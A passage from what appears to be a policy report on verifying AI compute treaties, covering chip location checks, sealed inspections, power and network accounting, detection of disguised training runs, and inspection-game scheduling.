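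TEE Anchor also protects against some key theft. A key taken from an outside machine still leads back to that machine's identifier, which the organisation never certified. But Sakurai assumes that no attacker can reach the organisation's own machines. If the organisation is the Prover, it can certify any machine and extract keys from the ones it has certified.

The idea becomes more useful if someone other than the operator issues the certificates. The Proof of Cloud Alliance, which Sakurai compares with his own design, keeps a registry of which chip is at which location. Several independent organisations run it jointly, members can witness a machine in person, and each new entry needs a majority vote. Sakurai objects to the cost, which is a fair criticism for a company that only wants to vouch for its own servers, but a treaty would need inspectors on site anyway. Two rivals can't settle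 disputes by majority, so both would have to approve each entry. Either could then withdraw its approval as soon as a seal broke, without waiting for the chip's maker to act.

*PRA-TLS* (Sasaki, Ishikawa and colleagues, 2026) uses a key that depends on the individual processor. Two protected programs each derive the key, and one uses it to encrypt a random number from the Verifier. If the other program can't obtain the same result, the evidence came from a different machine. The design assumes that the core of the operating system can be trusted after start-up and that no attacker physically moves the TPM, but a Prover controls both the operating system and the TPM. Even when the check works, it shows only that the two programs share a machine, not which machine or where it is.

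All three designs were built for server processors. Using them in a data centre full of accelerators would require a further link between each processor and the accelerators it controls.

### What response times can show

A signal can't travel faster than light, whoever owns the building. In a delay-based check, a server at a known location sends a chip a random number, the chip signs it and returns it, and the server measures the time. IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, an American think tank, called such schemes the most promising approach to locating AI chips. Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips* puts the speed of internet signals at about two-thirds of the speed of light, or roughly 200 km per millisecond. The signal has to travel both ways, so

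greatest possible distance = 200 km per millisecond × round-trip time ÷ 2.

A reply within 1 millisecond places the chip within 100 km if the signal travels through optical fibre. Radio signals travel at nearly the full speed of light, so a cautious Verifier would allow 150 km.

| Round-trip time, excluding the chip's own work | Greatest distance through fibre | What the Verifier could tell apart |
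|---|---|---|
| 10 milliseconds | 1,000 km | Distant countries |
| 1 millisecond | 100 km | Regions |
| 10 microseconds | 1 km | Neighbouring sites |
| 100 nanoseconds | 10 m | Racks in one hall |

*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes combining delay measurements from several servers to estimate a chip's position. According to the paper, indirect routes and congestion lengthen the delay. This can make a chip seem farther away than it is, but never nearer. A fast reply is therefore good evidence that whatever holds the key is close by, while a slow reply is ambiguous.

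Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* reports a successful demonstration of location verification with H100 chips. Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, rate the method as highly effective and think it could be in use within about a year. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* estimates that it will take two to four years and calls its precision relatively low. These assessments differ partly because they serve different purposes. An export official often needs to know only whether a chip is in the right country, whereas a Verifier may need to distinguish a declared site from a hidden building 30 km away.

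The Verifier could do this by placing its own timing server inside the declared site, but the main difficulty is then the chip's signing time. Parno found that the TPMs of 2008 needed half a second or more to sign, and the time varied considerably. Light could circle the Earth almost four times in half a second. Faster signing helps only if the Verifier also knows precisely how long it takes. An uncertainty of 10 microseconds in the signing time makes the distance uncertain by 1 km, so the Verifier could still rule out the building 30 km away. Distinguishing between racks 10 m apart would require knowing the signing time to within about 100 nanoseconds.

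Timing the reply also has little value if the Prover has copied the key, because a nearby computer could then reply instead of the registered accelerator.

### Recognising a chip by its physical differences

In *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, Tee and Happel (2026) propose identifying accelerators by small manufacturing differences instead of stored keys. In their test program, many parts of the chip race to increase a shared counter, and the order in which they succeed differs slightly from one chip to another. The Verifier chooses a starting number, or *seed*, that changes this order, so the Prover can't reuse an earlier answer.

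The program ran on 24 NVIDIA H200 chips, with two seeds and ten runs per seed. A single run matched the right chip 98.8% of the time. Taking the better of two runs raised this to 100%, but with so few chips the true figure could be as low as 98.5%. At the worked-example site, an error rate of 1.2% would mean about 1,200 false alarms per round of checks, so the Verifier would have to repeat failed tests before accusing anyone.

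The method requires someone to record each chip's answers in advance. If the Verifier wanted a fresh seed for every day of a five-year agreement, each accelerator would need about 12 hours of recording, at the experiment's 2.9 seconds per run and eight runs per seed. All 100,000 accelerators could do this at the same time, so it would occupy the site for roughly half a day. The Verifier would have to keep the unused seeds secret.

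Tee and Happel haven't yet shown that the patterns survive transport, temperature changes or years of use. They also haven't shown that a capable opponent couldn't imitate a chip or run the program faster than expected. Speed matters because they want to combine the fingerprint with a delay check. If the Prover could shorten the 2.9-second run by 1%, it would gain 29 milliseconds, enough to hide a move of 2,900 km. For now, the fingerprint is more promising for helping inspectors recognise a chip than for locating it from afar.

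### Inspectors at the rack

An inspector can also compare the serial numbers of sampled accelerators with the registry. Avellar and Grunewald recommend this for high-risk exports and rate its effectiveness as high, although it is intrusive and labour-intensive. Video inspections cost less but are easier to stage, including with AI-generated footage.

A matching serial number does not prove that a machine is the original. In 2026, US prosecutors charged three men affiliated with the server maker Super Micro with conspiring to smuggle chips to China. According to Avellar and Grunewald's account of the indictment, the scheme used non-working replica servers with manufacturer labels and serial-number stickers to replace equipment that had already left, and one defendant posed as an assistant from a local law firm during an inspection. Avellar and Grunewald advise inspectors to check the credentials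 of everyone who accompanies them, examine labels for tampering and confirm that the equipment works.

A treaty inspection would also have to connect the label to the key. Parno's direct hardware connection suggests how to do it:

1. The Verifier picks registry entries at random, and the Prover has to show inspectors those accelerators at short notice.
2. Inspectors examine the seal, the serial number and the casing.
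3. Technicians move the accelerator to a test computer that both sides have examined and that has no outside connection.
4. The accelerator signs a fresh random number, and inspectors compare its key, and if possible its physical fingerprint, with the registry.
5. The technicians put the accelerator back, and the inspectors seal it again.

The test computer replaces the Prover's software, which could otherwise fetch the answer from somewhere else. The test computer's memory would have to stay in the building or be destroyed, because it might hold traces of the Prover's work. Avellar and Grunewald suggest a related check for exports, in which the buyer must return a randomly chosen chip at short notice.

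If 1,000 of the site's 100,000 entries didn't match the accelerators in the racks, inspectors would need to test 230 for a 90% chance of finding at least one.

### What remains when the Prover owns the building

| Defence | What it assumes | Usefulness against a Prover that owns the building |
|---|---|---|
| Start-up binding (Rezabek and colleagues) | An honest operator that doesn't tamper with its machines | Little |
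| Certificates for an organisation's machines (Sakurai) | An honest issuer, and machines that attackers can't reach | Useful if inspectors approve each entry and seals hold |
| Shared machine key (Sasaki and colleagues) | A sound operating system and a TPM that stays in place | Little |
| Response timing | A key that is still only in the chip, and a known signing time | Good for ruling out distant sites |
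| Physical fingerprints (Tee and Happel) | A chip that nobody can imitate | Promising but untested |
| Serial numbers and key tests under seals | Free choice of machines, and sound seals | Strong for the machines tested |

Inspection and sealing therefore have to come first, and the remote checks then extend their results to the periods between visits. A seal preserves the link between a serial number and a key, and makes it harder for the Prover to open the machine and copy the key unnoticed. Network taps can help detect a live relay to another site, because its traffic has to cross a monitored link, but they wouldn't detect a copied key used inside the building.

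Seals can't protect a key that the Prover copied before the first inspection. This is a serious problem for the millions of accelerators already in use, because no one can tell from a signature whether another copy of its key exists. For new accelerators, the factory could record the key and the fingerprint, and inspectors could seal the machine before the Prover has unsupervised access to it. For those already in use, inspectors could record the fingerprint on their first visit, since it doesn't depend on the key, but it is still unproven that the fingerprint is hard to imitate.

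When a seal fails, inspectors can confirm that the right accelerator is still in the rack, but not that its key is still secret. Nobody can replace an H100's built-in key, so the Verifier would have to either stop relying on that accelerator's reports or replace the accelerator.

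## Comparing declared compute with power, network and heat measurements

Computing uses power, gives off heat and usually involves sending data to other machines. A Verifier that no longer trusts an accelerator's reports can still measure all three with outside instruments, no matter who holds the chip's keys. These measurements are most useful for compute accounting.

### The compute balance

The calculation resembles the one for nuclear material unaccounted for, except that the Verifier has to estimate the total instead of reading it from a ledger:

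unexplained computing = (chips × peak speed × achievable utilisation × time) − declared work.

At the worked-example site, the bracketed term is 3.0 × 10^24 FLOP per day. If the Prover declared 2.7 × 10^24 FLOP and re-execution supported the declaration, a tenth of the day's capacity would remain unexplained.

Inspectors can count the chips and test their peak speed against a reference chip. If they suspect the maker of understating that speed, they can scan opened chips. Achievable utilisation is much harder to establish. According to Baker and colleagues, it ranges from below 1% to about 90%, depending on the work, the hardware and the software. Suppose the Prover's declared run of 8 × 10^25 FLOP takes 53 days on half of the site's accelerators, at 35% utilisation. If better software could have reached 50%, the run would have needed only 37 days. The Prover could then have done another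 3.4 × 10^25 FLOP, about a third of the cap, on the same machines within the 53 days, while still declaring the first run accurately.

Baker and colleagues list estimating the best utilisation a workload could reach as an open research problem. A Verifier could start from what developers have achieved on similar jobs and clusters, or model the workload theoretically, but they expect significant uncertainty either way. The range is narrower for large training runs, where developers commonly reach about 50%. A Prover could hide work if the estimate is too low, and an honest Prover would look guilty if it is too high.

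They describe three ways to draw up the balance.

| Method | How the Verifier estimates the total | What it subtracts | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Efficient execution | Counts the hours that chips were active | The chip-hours the declared work would need if run efficiently | Knowing the best utilisation |
| Energy | Converts power draw into operations | The declared operations, plus an allowance for repeated ones | Operations per unit of energy vary |
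| Signature | Counts the hours that chips were active | The chip-hours whose power or traffic pattern fits the declared work | Other work might produce the same pattern |

The energy method multiplies the power draw at each moment by the operations a chip does per joule, and adds up the results. If the worked-example site drew a steady 100 MW, it would use 8.6 × 10^12 joules a day, so 3.0 × 10^24 FLOP would correspond to about 3.5 × 10^11 operations per joule. But that ratio depends on the type of arithmetic, how much data moves to and from memory, and the chip's temperature and wear. It also falls as clock speed rises, because a faster clock raises power draw by more than it raises output. One power reading can therefore fit several workloads with different totals, and Baker and colleagues would ask the Prover to produce the results of one of them.

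Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) say in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* that total energy sets only a weak limit on how much computing a deceptive operator could hide. Kimpson (2026) adds in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* that this limit becomes much tighter if the Verifier can re-run the declared work. A power meter is therefore much more useful when combined with re-execution.

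### How much work an error can hide

If the Verifier's estimate of the site's total compute is uncertain by 5%, a Prover that knew this could do 5% more work than it declared every day without creating a clear discrepancy. The extra work comes to about 1.5 × 10^23 FLOP a day, so a hidden run would need about 660 days to reach 10^26 FLOP. The table repeats the calculation for other errors and for the draft treaty's cap of 10^24 FLOP.

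| Error in the balance | Hidden work per day | Equivalent accelerators | Time to reach 10^26 FLOP | Time to reach 10^24 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 6.0 × 10^23 FLOP | 20,000 | 165 days | 40 hours |
| 5% | 1.5 × 10^23 FLOP | 5,000 | 660 days | 7 days |
| 1% | 3.0 × 10^22 FLOP | 1,000 | 9 years | 33 days |
| 0.1% | 3.0 × 10^21 FLOP | 100 | 90 years | 330 days |

With a cap of 10^26, even a fairly crude balance forces the Prover to spread a violation over almost two years, and an error of 1% makes the violation pointless. With a cap of 10^24, the same 1% error would let the Prover commit a violation every month. To limit the Prover to one violation a year, the Verifier would need to reduce the error to about 0.1%. That looks infeasible, because Meta's throughput when training Llama 3 varied by 1–2% with the time of day alone.

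The figures also assume a single site. If a state had ten such sites and could train across them, computing hidden within a 5% error at each would reach 10^26 in about 66 days. A Verifier should therefore set the tolerable error for a state's total declared computing.

As in nuclear material accounting, averaging over many days would reduce random errors but not a constant error, such as an estimate of achievable utilisation that is too low.

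Baker and colleagues conclude that devices outside the chips are suitable when a small fraction of undeclared computing isn't a major concern. They expect this to be most true in the early years of an agreement, because the computing needed for a given AI capability falls over time while the total available grows.

### What each instrument can distinguish

Where the Verifier places its electricity meters affects both the error and the cost. A few standard meters can cover a whole building, but the Verifier then has to subtract the power used by cooling, ordinary processors and network equipment. Metering each accelerator is more precise but may require redesigning the servers. A compromise is to meter the unit that distributes power to each server. With eight accelerators per server, the worked-example site would need 12,500 such meters. Closer metering also makes a concentrated violation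 easier to see, since a hidden run on 5,000 accelerators would use only 5% of the building's power but nearly all the power in its own racks. However, Ansari points out that total power alone can't distinguish AI training from climate simulation, molecular dynamics or financial modelling.

Network traffic is better at separating training from inference. Chips that train a model together exchange *gradients*, the corrections to its weights, at every step, while a small group of chips can answer questions with little outside traffic. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* therefore proposes restricting chips to groups of, say, 128, with fast connections inside each group but only a thin link to everything else. The link could carry text but not gradients. The Verifier would need physical access but no access to code. Like the tapped pods, such groups would be less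 effective against training methods that communicate little. The thin link also doesn't limit training inside a single group, which would need decades to reach 10^26 FLOP but only 258 days to reach 10^24.

Cooling equipment gives the Verifier a second estimate of power, because nearly all the electricity that computers use turns into heat. The Verifier can calculate the heat from the coolant's flow and its rise in temperature. The check is coarse: if the coolant warms by 10 °C, a thermometer error of half a degree puts the result off by 5%. It also responds too slowly to show the rapid rhythm of training. It is mainly useful for detecting a secret power supply, since an unmetered 10 MW would still add 10 MW to the cooling load. Baker and colleagues treat cooling and heat as a sanity check on the power readings.

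An accelerator's memory use shows whether it has room for another job. The Verifier can check this with Cankaya's test, which fills spare memory with random data and demands pieces of it under a deadline. If an accelerator has 80 GB of memory and its declared job needs 60 GB, the Verifier would fill the other 20 GB. If a hidden job had overwritten a tenth of the filler, 50 random requests would have a 99.5% chance of including a missing piece. The test doesn't measure how many operations the chip has done, and it covers only the moments when the Verifier runs it, so the timing has to be unpredictable. The amount of filler would also have to change for services whose memory use varies with demand. According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, FlexHEG's secure processor could instead compare the memory's contents with the declared job, which would reveal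 more if both sides trusted the processor.

### Experiments in recognising training

The signature method works only if a chip's physical behaviour reveals what it is doing. In April 2026, Ansari cited classifiers that had identified AI training with 95% accuracy across ten model architectures, but only when nobody was trying to hide it. He found no published false-alarm rates for detecting training from power. Four studies later that year tested whether the method works when someone deliberately disguises the chip's activity.

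Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a current probe to the power supply of one NVIDIA H200 and recorded 930 five-second traces from 17 language models and 25 non-AI workloads. Their classifier separated training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy on models it hadn't seen. Training was particularly recognisable from the weight update in each step. They then recorded 680 traces of training disguised as inference. By Kimpson's account, the hardest disguise cut detection to between 48% and 88%, and a second test that looked for each weight update restored it to at least 98%. The disguises also cut training throughput by 28% to 69%.

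In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) used accelerators' own telemetry. Their classifier was 98% accurate across nine types of GPU, with accuracy falling to between 43% and 87% on the hardest disguised workloads. The method needs no new sensors, but the Prover controls the hardware and software that produce the readings.

Both classifiers learned from labelled examples of training, so they can misclassify training that is disguised in a new way or honest work of a new kind. Kimpson ran two published versions of Gargiulo and Kulp's classifier on his own recordings. One classified as training every sample of *prefill*, the stage in which a model processes a prompt. The other flagged almost none of the prefill but missed the best-hidden training run.

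In Kimpson's approach, the Verifier instead records the permitted work on the Prover's own chip and later flags anything that looks different, so the detector needs no examples of cheating. He recorded 23.4 hours of current from one H200 running a small model of 168 million parameters. The detector caught all 188 episodes of training hidden among declared inference, typically within 3 seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work.

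| Study | Signal | Hardware | Result without disguise | Result with disguise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gargiulo and Kulp | Supply current | One H200 | 97% accuracy | 48–88% detection for the hardest disguise, at least 98% with a second test |
| Rahman and Tajdari | The chip's own readings | Nine types of GPU | 98% accuracy | 43–87% on the hardest workloads |
| Kimpson | Supply current | One H200 | All honest training flagged in development data | 188 of 188 hidden episodes caught |
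| Kimpson and colleagues | Power of a whole facility | Simulation only | At least 96% detection, 1% false alarms | 87% of the best-hidden runs caught within a day |

Kimpson's false-alarm rate of one in 8.8 hours would be far too high for a large site. If every accelerator at the worked-example site raised false alarms at that rate, the Verifier would receive about 270,000 a day. The rate is also uncertain, because the tested chip was idle for most of the 8.8 hours and answered questions for less than half an hour. A Verifier could ignore isolated alarms and respond only when many accelerators raised them together, since a large hidden run would need thousands of accelerators. Nobody has tested this on a cluster.

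The method also depends on the reference recording. If the recording leaves out a permitted type of work, the monitor raises constant alarms and the Verifier soon notices the mistake. If the Prover secretly trains a model during the recording, the monitor can learn to treat training as permitted and raise no alarm. Kimpson therefore advises Verifiers to witness the recording. Kimpson also advises spreading it over several days, since a monitor based on a single day's recording flagged 29% of the same work on other days. Verifiers should also test the monitor with known training that closely resembles the permitted work, because a corrupted monitor can still detect more obvious training.

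Recording reference measurements need not expose the Prover's data. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* predicts that a chip's activity will look much the same whether a model answers questions about sport or about cybersecurity. Inspectors could therefore record the activity while the model answers harmless questions and leave before it handles secret ones. It is still unclear how finely the Verifier must define each workload. For example, the same model may produce different measurements on 16 chips than on 128.

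Kimpson and colleagues studied a meter much further from the chips, at the entrance to a whole facility. Large training runs alternate between computing and communicating about once a second, so the site's power use rises and falls in a rhythm. Their detector uses a method from sonar to track that rhythm as it speeds up or slows down. In simulations, it needed a meter that took at least two readings a second and averaged each over no more than half a second. With one-second averaging, detection dropped to 32%, so a meter that records only hourly totals would not work for this.

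The most effective disguise tested hid up to 73% of five-minute observations, but a full day of monitoring still caught 87% of the runs, with about one false alarm per thousand days. In small training experiments, the disguise also required 93% more computing to reach the same result. With that overhead, a Prover already hiding a run within a 5% error would need about 1,280 days, instead of 660, to match an ordinary run of 10^26 FLOP.

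These results apply to a site that has mostly switched to training, not to a violation small enough to fit inside the error band. In the main simulations, the forbidden run accounted for 90% of the AI load, and the smallest share tested was 20%. The simulated background also included small training runs that together made up 5% of the load, which the detector was set to tolerate. Detecting a run on 5,000 accelerators at the worked-example site would therefore probably require meters on the racks.

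### Honest reasons for a mismatch

Hardware failures alone could produce a gap of 5%. At the rate Meta reported for Llama 3, half of the site in the worked example would have about 24 failures a day. If each stopped the declared run for three minutes, the run would lose 72 minutes, or 5% of the day. The Prover can support this explanation, because stalled chips draw less power and the run restarts from a saved checkpoint whose hash the Verifier may already hold. Counting only the hours when chips were active removes much of the gap and also accounts for chips that sat idle for lack of customers.

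Some sites deliberately run below their best speed. A company that promises customers quick answers, for example, may process fewer requests at once, which lowers utilisation. Baker and colleagues suggest checking the response times customers actually receive. They also suggest that the Verifier give technical help, possibly for payment, to a Prover whose engineers can't reach the assumed utilisation. Rivals may be reluctant to share such expertise, but the possible gain is limited because large training runs already reach about half of the theoretical maximum.

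Duplicated computation can make the measured total larger than the declared one. Training software often recalculates intermediate values because fetching them from memory would be slower, so the hardware performs more operations than the training needs. The agreement could cap the ratio of operations performed to operations needed. Forbidding all repetition would simplify the accounting but make training considerably less efficient. If the Prover had to store and reuse its answers to customers, few duplicates would have a legitimate reason, so a search for near-duplicates would work better.

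A site that did scientific computing would have to declare it in advance, because Kimpson's monitor was in alarm 99.8% of the time while the chip ran undeclared non-AI programs. Baker and colleagues suggest moving non-AI work to ordinary processors where possible. Otherwise, a Verifier could re-run a physics simulation between two saved states, much as it re-runs training between checkpoints, or read the code if it isn't sensitive.

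An alarm from the signature method means only that the chip did something outside its declaration. Kimpson found that a run looked the same as real training even when it discarded every weight update and so trained nothing. He compares an alarm to an anomaly in nuclear safeguards, which requires inspectors to investigate but isn't a finding of guilt.

### Protecting the meters

All of these comparisons fail if the Prover can change the readings. Numbers from the Prover's own building-management system are just another declaration by the Prover. Kimpson and colleagues therefore assume that the Verifier owns the power meter, chooses its specification and can detect tampering, while the Prover controls everything behind it. Baker and colleagues would add tamper-evident packaging and cameras, and would have inspectors look for hidden cables and unmetered backup generators.

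The Prover needs protection too, because a Verifier's meter could overstate the power draw or contain a spying device. Baker and colleagues propose that inspectors read the logs on site under supervision, and that the Prover open a random sample of the meters. The Prover could also install its own sealed meter on the same cable, so that neither side could alter the record alone. A meter that always read 1% low would leave 3.0 × 10^22 FLOP a day undetected, as much as 1,000 accelerators perform. Both sides should therefore choose meters from different makers and calibrate them together before sealing.

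A battery between the meter and the accelerators could smooth out training's power fluctuations before they reach the meter. Operators may install such batteries simply because rapid swings in demand cause problems for the electricity grid. The Verifier could look for the fluctuations with a second meter on the battery, which would have to charge and discharge in the same rhythm to flatten the load. The battery wouldn't hide the day's total energy use, since it has to draw whatever it later supplies.

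A monitoring system also has to measure the power reaching a chip by every route, or meter the whole server. Kimpson's probe measured the current in the H200's auxiliary cable but missed the current that the card drew through its slot on the circuit board.

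## Planning inspections and responding to discrepancies

Seals, hashes and meters produce far more evidence than a Verifier can examine, and a Prover will limit how often inspectors can visit. The Verifier therefore has to decide how many records to check and when to visit. It also needs a plan for handling discrepancies, which will be common at a site of 100,000 accelerators and will usually have innocent causes.

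### How many records to check

Suppose that a share p of the Prover's records is false and that the Verifier checks k records at random. Each check has a chance of 1 − p of landing on an honest record. The chance that all k checks do so is (1 − p)^k, which means that

chance of finding at least one false record = 1 − (1 − p)^k.

If one record in 1,000 is false, the chance that 3,200 checks find no false record is 0.999^3,200, or about 4%. This gives the 96% chance of detection that Cankaya and colleagues report for their gateway. The chance doesn't depend on the total number of records, so 3,200 checks work as well on a billion records as on a million if the same share is false. A 95% chance of detection takes about 3/p checks, where p is the share of false records. That is 300 checks if 1% of records are false and 30,000 if 0.01% are.

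The smallest share of a site's work that matters depends on the cap. At the worked-example site, 0.1% of a year's work is 1.1 × 10^24 FLOP, which is about a hundredth of the 10^26 cap but exceeds the draft treaty's cap of 10^24. Checks would also detect large violations quickly. A total of 3,200 checks a year is about nine a day. If a forbidden run used a tenth of the site under false declarations, nine checks would have a 61% chance of finding a false record on the first day, rising to 98% by the end of the fourth.

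The formula depends on conditions that a dishonest Prover will try to break. The Verifier has to choose records at random, and only after the Prover has committed to them. Otherwise, the Prover could falsify only the records unlikely to be checked. Each check also has to detect a false record. If checks detected only half of the false records they examined, the 96% would fall to 80%. The records also have to be complete. Work that the Prover left out has to be detected in other ways, including visits by inspectors, who see only what is happening while they are there.

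### The chance of detection that deters cheating

Let G be a covert Prover's gain from an undetected violation, L its loss if the Verifier catches it, and d the chance of detection. Cheating is then worth (1 − d) × G − d × L on average, which is negative when

d > G / (G + L).

With a gain of 1 and a penalty of 4, cheating has a negative expected value once the chance of detection exceeds 20%. The Verifier can therefore deter a violation that it would usually miss. Suppose inspectors visit in four randomly chosen months of the year, and a visit during a violation exposes it 90% of the time. The full site in the worked example needs about a month to reach the cap. The chance that a visit falls in that month and exposes the violation is 4/12 × 0.9 = 30%, which is above the 20% threshold.

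This assumes that a Prover loses its gain when the Verifier catches it. If the Prover has already copied the forbidden model to a safe place, it keeps the gain even if caught, and the chance of detection has to exceed G / L, or 25% in the example. Catching a violation during a run is therefore more useful than catching it afterwards.

### Why visits have to be unpredictable

If the four visits came on fixed dates, the Prover could always fit a one-month violation between them, and the 30% would drop to zero. Random dates prevent this, but after the fourth visit the Prover knows that the rest of the year is free of inspections. If the Verifier drew four months by lottery in January, the last visit would fall before December in two-thirds of years, and a Prover that waited would then have at least one safe month.

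Game theorists have studied this problem since the 1960s. An *inspection game* is a mathematical model of an inspector and an inspected party with opposing interests. *Inspection games in arms control* (Avenhaus, Canty and colleagues, 1996) describes the ideal inspection scheme as one that induces legal behaviour. In an early example, Dresher of the RAND Corporation worked out how best to use a limited number of inspections (*A Sampling Inspection Problem in Arms Control Agreements*, 1962). According to von Stengel's *Recursive Inspection Games* (2014), the inspected party in Dresher's game can count the inspections and wants to commit one violation, and an inspection in the same period as the violation always detects it.

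The smallest version has two months and one visit. Keep the gain of 1 and the penalty of 4, and let x be the chance that the inspector comes in the first month. A Prover that cheats at once expects (1 − x) × 1 − x × 4, or 1 − 5x. A Prover that waits will learn whether the visit has happened. With probability x it has, and cheating in the second month is safe and worth 1. Otherwise the inspector is certain to come in the second month, so the Prover complies and gets nothing. Waiting is therefore worth x. The inspector does best by making the two options equal:

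1 − 5x = x, so x = 1/6.

With a higher x, the Prover would gain more by waiting, and with a lower x it would gain more by cheating at once. Choosing x = 1/6 limits its expected gain to 1/6.

Von Stengel gives a general formula for n months, m visits and a penalty b times the gain. The Prover's expected gain is

C(n − 1, m) ÷ [C(n, 0) × b^m + C(n, 1) × b^(m−1) + … + C(n, m)],

where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i months out of n. The table applies it to a year with b = 4.

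| Visits in the year | Best chance of a visit in the first month | Prover's expected gain |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6% | 0.69 |
| 2 | 12% | 0.42 |
| 3 | 16% | 0.22 |
| 4 | 18% | 0.10 |
| 7 | 20% | 0.001 |

With four visits, the inspector should come in the first month with a probability of only 18%, rather than the 33% of a simple lottery, because every early visit leaves fewer to threaten with later. A Prover that waited for the fourth visit would expect to gain 0.67 under the lottery, compared with 0.10 under this schedule. Its expected gain stays above zero as long as there are fewer visits than months, because the visits could run out early.

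Dropping the annual quota removes this weakness. If the Verifier made a separate random draw every month, with a 25% chance of a visit, the Prover could not use past visits to predict future ones. A one-month violation would always face a 22.5% chance of detection, above the 20% needed, with an average of only three visits a year. The disadvantage for the Prover is that visits would no longer be capped, and in about one year in 70 it would receive seven or more.

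A real violation may also consist of many steps, such as the months of a long training run, with most of the value coming from the last one. Von Stengel extends the game to repeated violations with different rewards and finds that the inspector's best schedule stays the same, as long as each violation's penalty is proportional to its reward. The Verifier can therefore plan its next visit without knowing how far a secret run has progressed.

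Announcing the inspection plan helps the Verifier. In Dresher's game both sides choose secretly, and the Prover sometimes cheats, because if it never did, the Verifier would have no reason to use its visits when they mattered. In 1966 Michael Maschler studied an inspector who publicly commits to the probabilities of inspecting and lets a "roulette wheel" decide. The Prover then complies as long as any visits remain. Suppose a detected violation harms the Verifier half as much as an undetected one. With four visits in twelve months, von Stengel's formulas put the Verifier's expected loss at 0.82 times the loss from an undetected violation without the announcement, and 0.10 times with it. Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir (2002), in *Inspection games*, consider this kind of public commitment a natural fit for inspectors.

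The Prover has to believe the announcement, so the two sides could draw the inspection schedule from a jointly chosen random number, as they do for the gateway's warden. If the Verifier committed to its share of the number in January and revealed it only in December, the Prover couldn't predict the visits but could confirm afterwards that nobody had manipulated the schedule.

### When the threat is not enough

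The 20% threshold assumes a penalty four times the gain. If the Prover expected a gain of 16 against the same penalty, the chance of detection would have to exceed 80% to deter it. If it expected a permanent lead over its rival, no realistic chance of detection would be high enough. According to War on the Rocks, monitoring is therefore most plausible while neither side can be sure that a temporary lead will last. A leader that expects a lasting advantage has little reason to accept monitoring.

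Deterrence also fails if nobody imposes the penalty. With L = 0, only certain detection would make cheating unprofitable. An uncertain penalty also weakens deterrence. If the Verifier detects 30% of violations but acts on only 60% of its findings, it penalizes 18% of violations, which is below the 20% threshold. The Verifier may well hesitate to act, because a proven violation is also a failure of its own regime. Maschler built this into his model by assuming that the inspector prefers compliance to catching a violation. War on the Rocks proposes that the parties agree in advance on what counts as a significant breach and what the consequences are, which would make it harder to hesitate.

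### Alarms without a violation

Honest records sometimes fail their checks because a memory chip has flipped a bit, a disk has died or the checking software has misread an unusual file. If there were a million automatic checks of hashes, certificates and meters a day and one in 100,000 gave a false alarm, the Verifier would receive ten false alarms a day. Treating each one as a violation would end the agreement within a week, but ignoring them all would let the Prover hide real violations among them.

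The number of alarms is informative even when a single alarm isn't. If faults are independent and average ten a day, more than 20 will occur on only about one day in 600. If 0.1% of the checked records were false, they would add 1,000 alarms a day. A Verifier that investigated only days with more than 20 alarms would let the Prover falsify about ten records per million. If the Verifier chose records to check in proportion to their computing, these false records would hide about 3 × 10^19 FLOP a day at the worked-example site. At that rate, the Prover would need about 9,000 years to reach the cap.

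More checks bring more false alarms. With 3,200 checks a day and the same error rate, the Verifier would receive about one false alarm a month and still have a 96% chance of noticing a false share of 0.1%. Extra checks can detect a smaller false share, but only until that share is about as small as the error rate.

Counting alarms doesn't help with rare, large gaps, such as a failed power meter or a lost month of records, because the Verifier has only one alarm and no average to compare it with.

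### Telling a fault from a violation

The Verifier can't tell from a mismatch alone whether the Prover cheated or a machine malfunctioned, and a Prover that can blame every mismatch on a malfunction has less to fear from detection. The Verifier can repeat a failed check on a different machine. If random errors affect one check in 100,000, one honest record in 10 billion will fail both checks. At a million checks a day, that is about once in 27 years. But a software bug causes the same failure every time, so the second machine should run different code.

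| Evidence | Suggests a fault | Suggests a violation |
|---|---|---|
| A second check on other equipment | The record passes | The record fails again |
| Where alarms occur | Scattered over machines and hours | Concentrated in one hall, one period or one customer's work |
| The Prover's explanation | A repair log that it committed to before the check | An account that it produced afterwards |
| Other instruments | Power and traffic fit the declared work | Power and traffic fit some other work |

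None of these is conclusive. A faulty batch of accelerators could also produce alarms in one hall, and a careful Prover could scatter its false records to imitate random faults. But then it would have to keep them about as rare as real faults, which limits how much work they can hide. Both sides should run the system together before the agreement takes effect, to learn which faults occur and how often.

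The parties can agree that some failures count against the Prover whatever the cause. Baker and colleagues note that refusing to cooperate could itself be a breach of procedure, and that the Verifier could presume the refusal conceals a real violation, as happens in nuclear non-proliferation. The same rule could apply to a Prover that repeatedly loses records.

### A ladder of responses

Baker and colleagues describe increasingly severe responses to ambiguous findings. For the worked-example site, they could take this form:

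| Step | What happens | What it costs the Prover |
|---|---|---|
| Clarification | The Verifier asks about the mismatch, and experts from both sides discuss the answer | Staff time |
| Wider disclosure | The Verifier checks more records from the suspect hall, and tests reveal more than a pass or fail | Some confidential information |
| Site visit | Inspectors recount and test the hall's accelerators and interview its staff | Disruption, and access to a sensitive building |
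| Temporary halt | The Prover switches off the suspect machines until the investigation ends | About $4.8 million a day for the whole site, at $2 per accelerator-hour |

Most cases should end at the first step. Studies of arms control recommend a permanent commission of experts to handle this step, so that governments don't have to open a diplomatic dispute over each anomaly. The second and third steps resemble the IAEA's remeasuring of a plant's stock, which is slow and expensive. Baker and colleagues see some value in the expense because it encourages the Prover to keep good records.

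Disclosure can also increase in stages. A result of a few kilobytes could leak part of an algorithm, but it is far too small to contain a large model's weights. If people have to read the declarations, the Prover's employees can do so before anyone from the Verifier does. The Verifier inspects code directly only in the last stage, because doing so gives up the confidentiality that the rest of the system protects.

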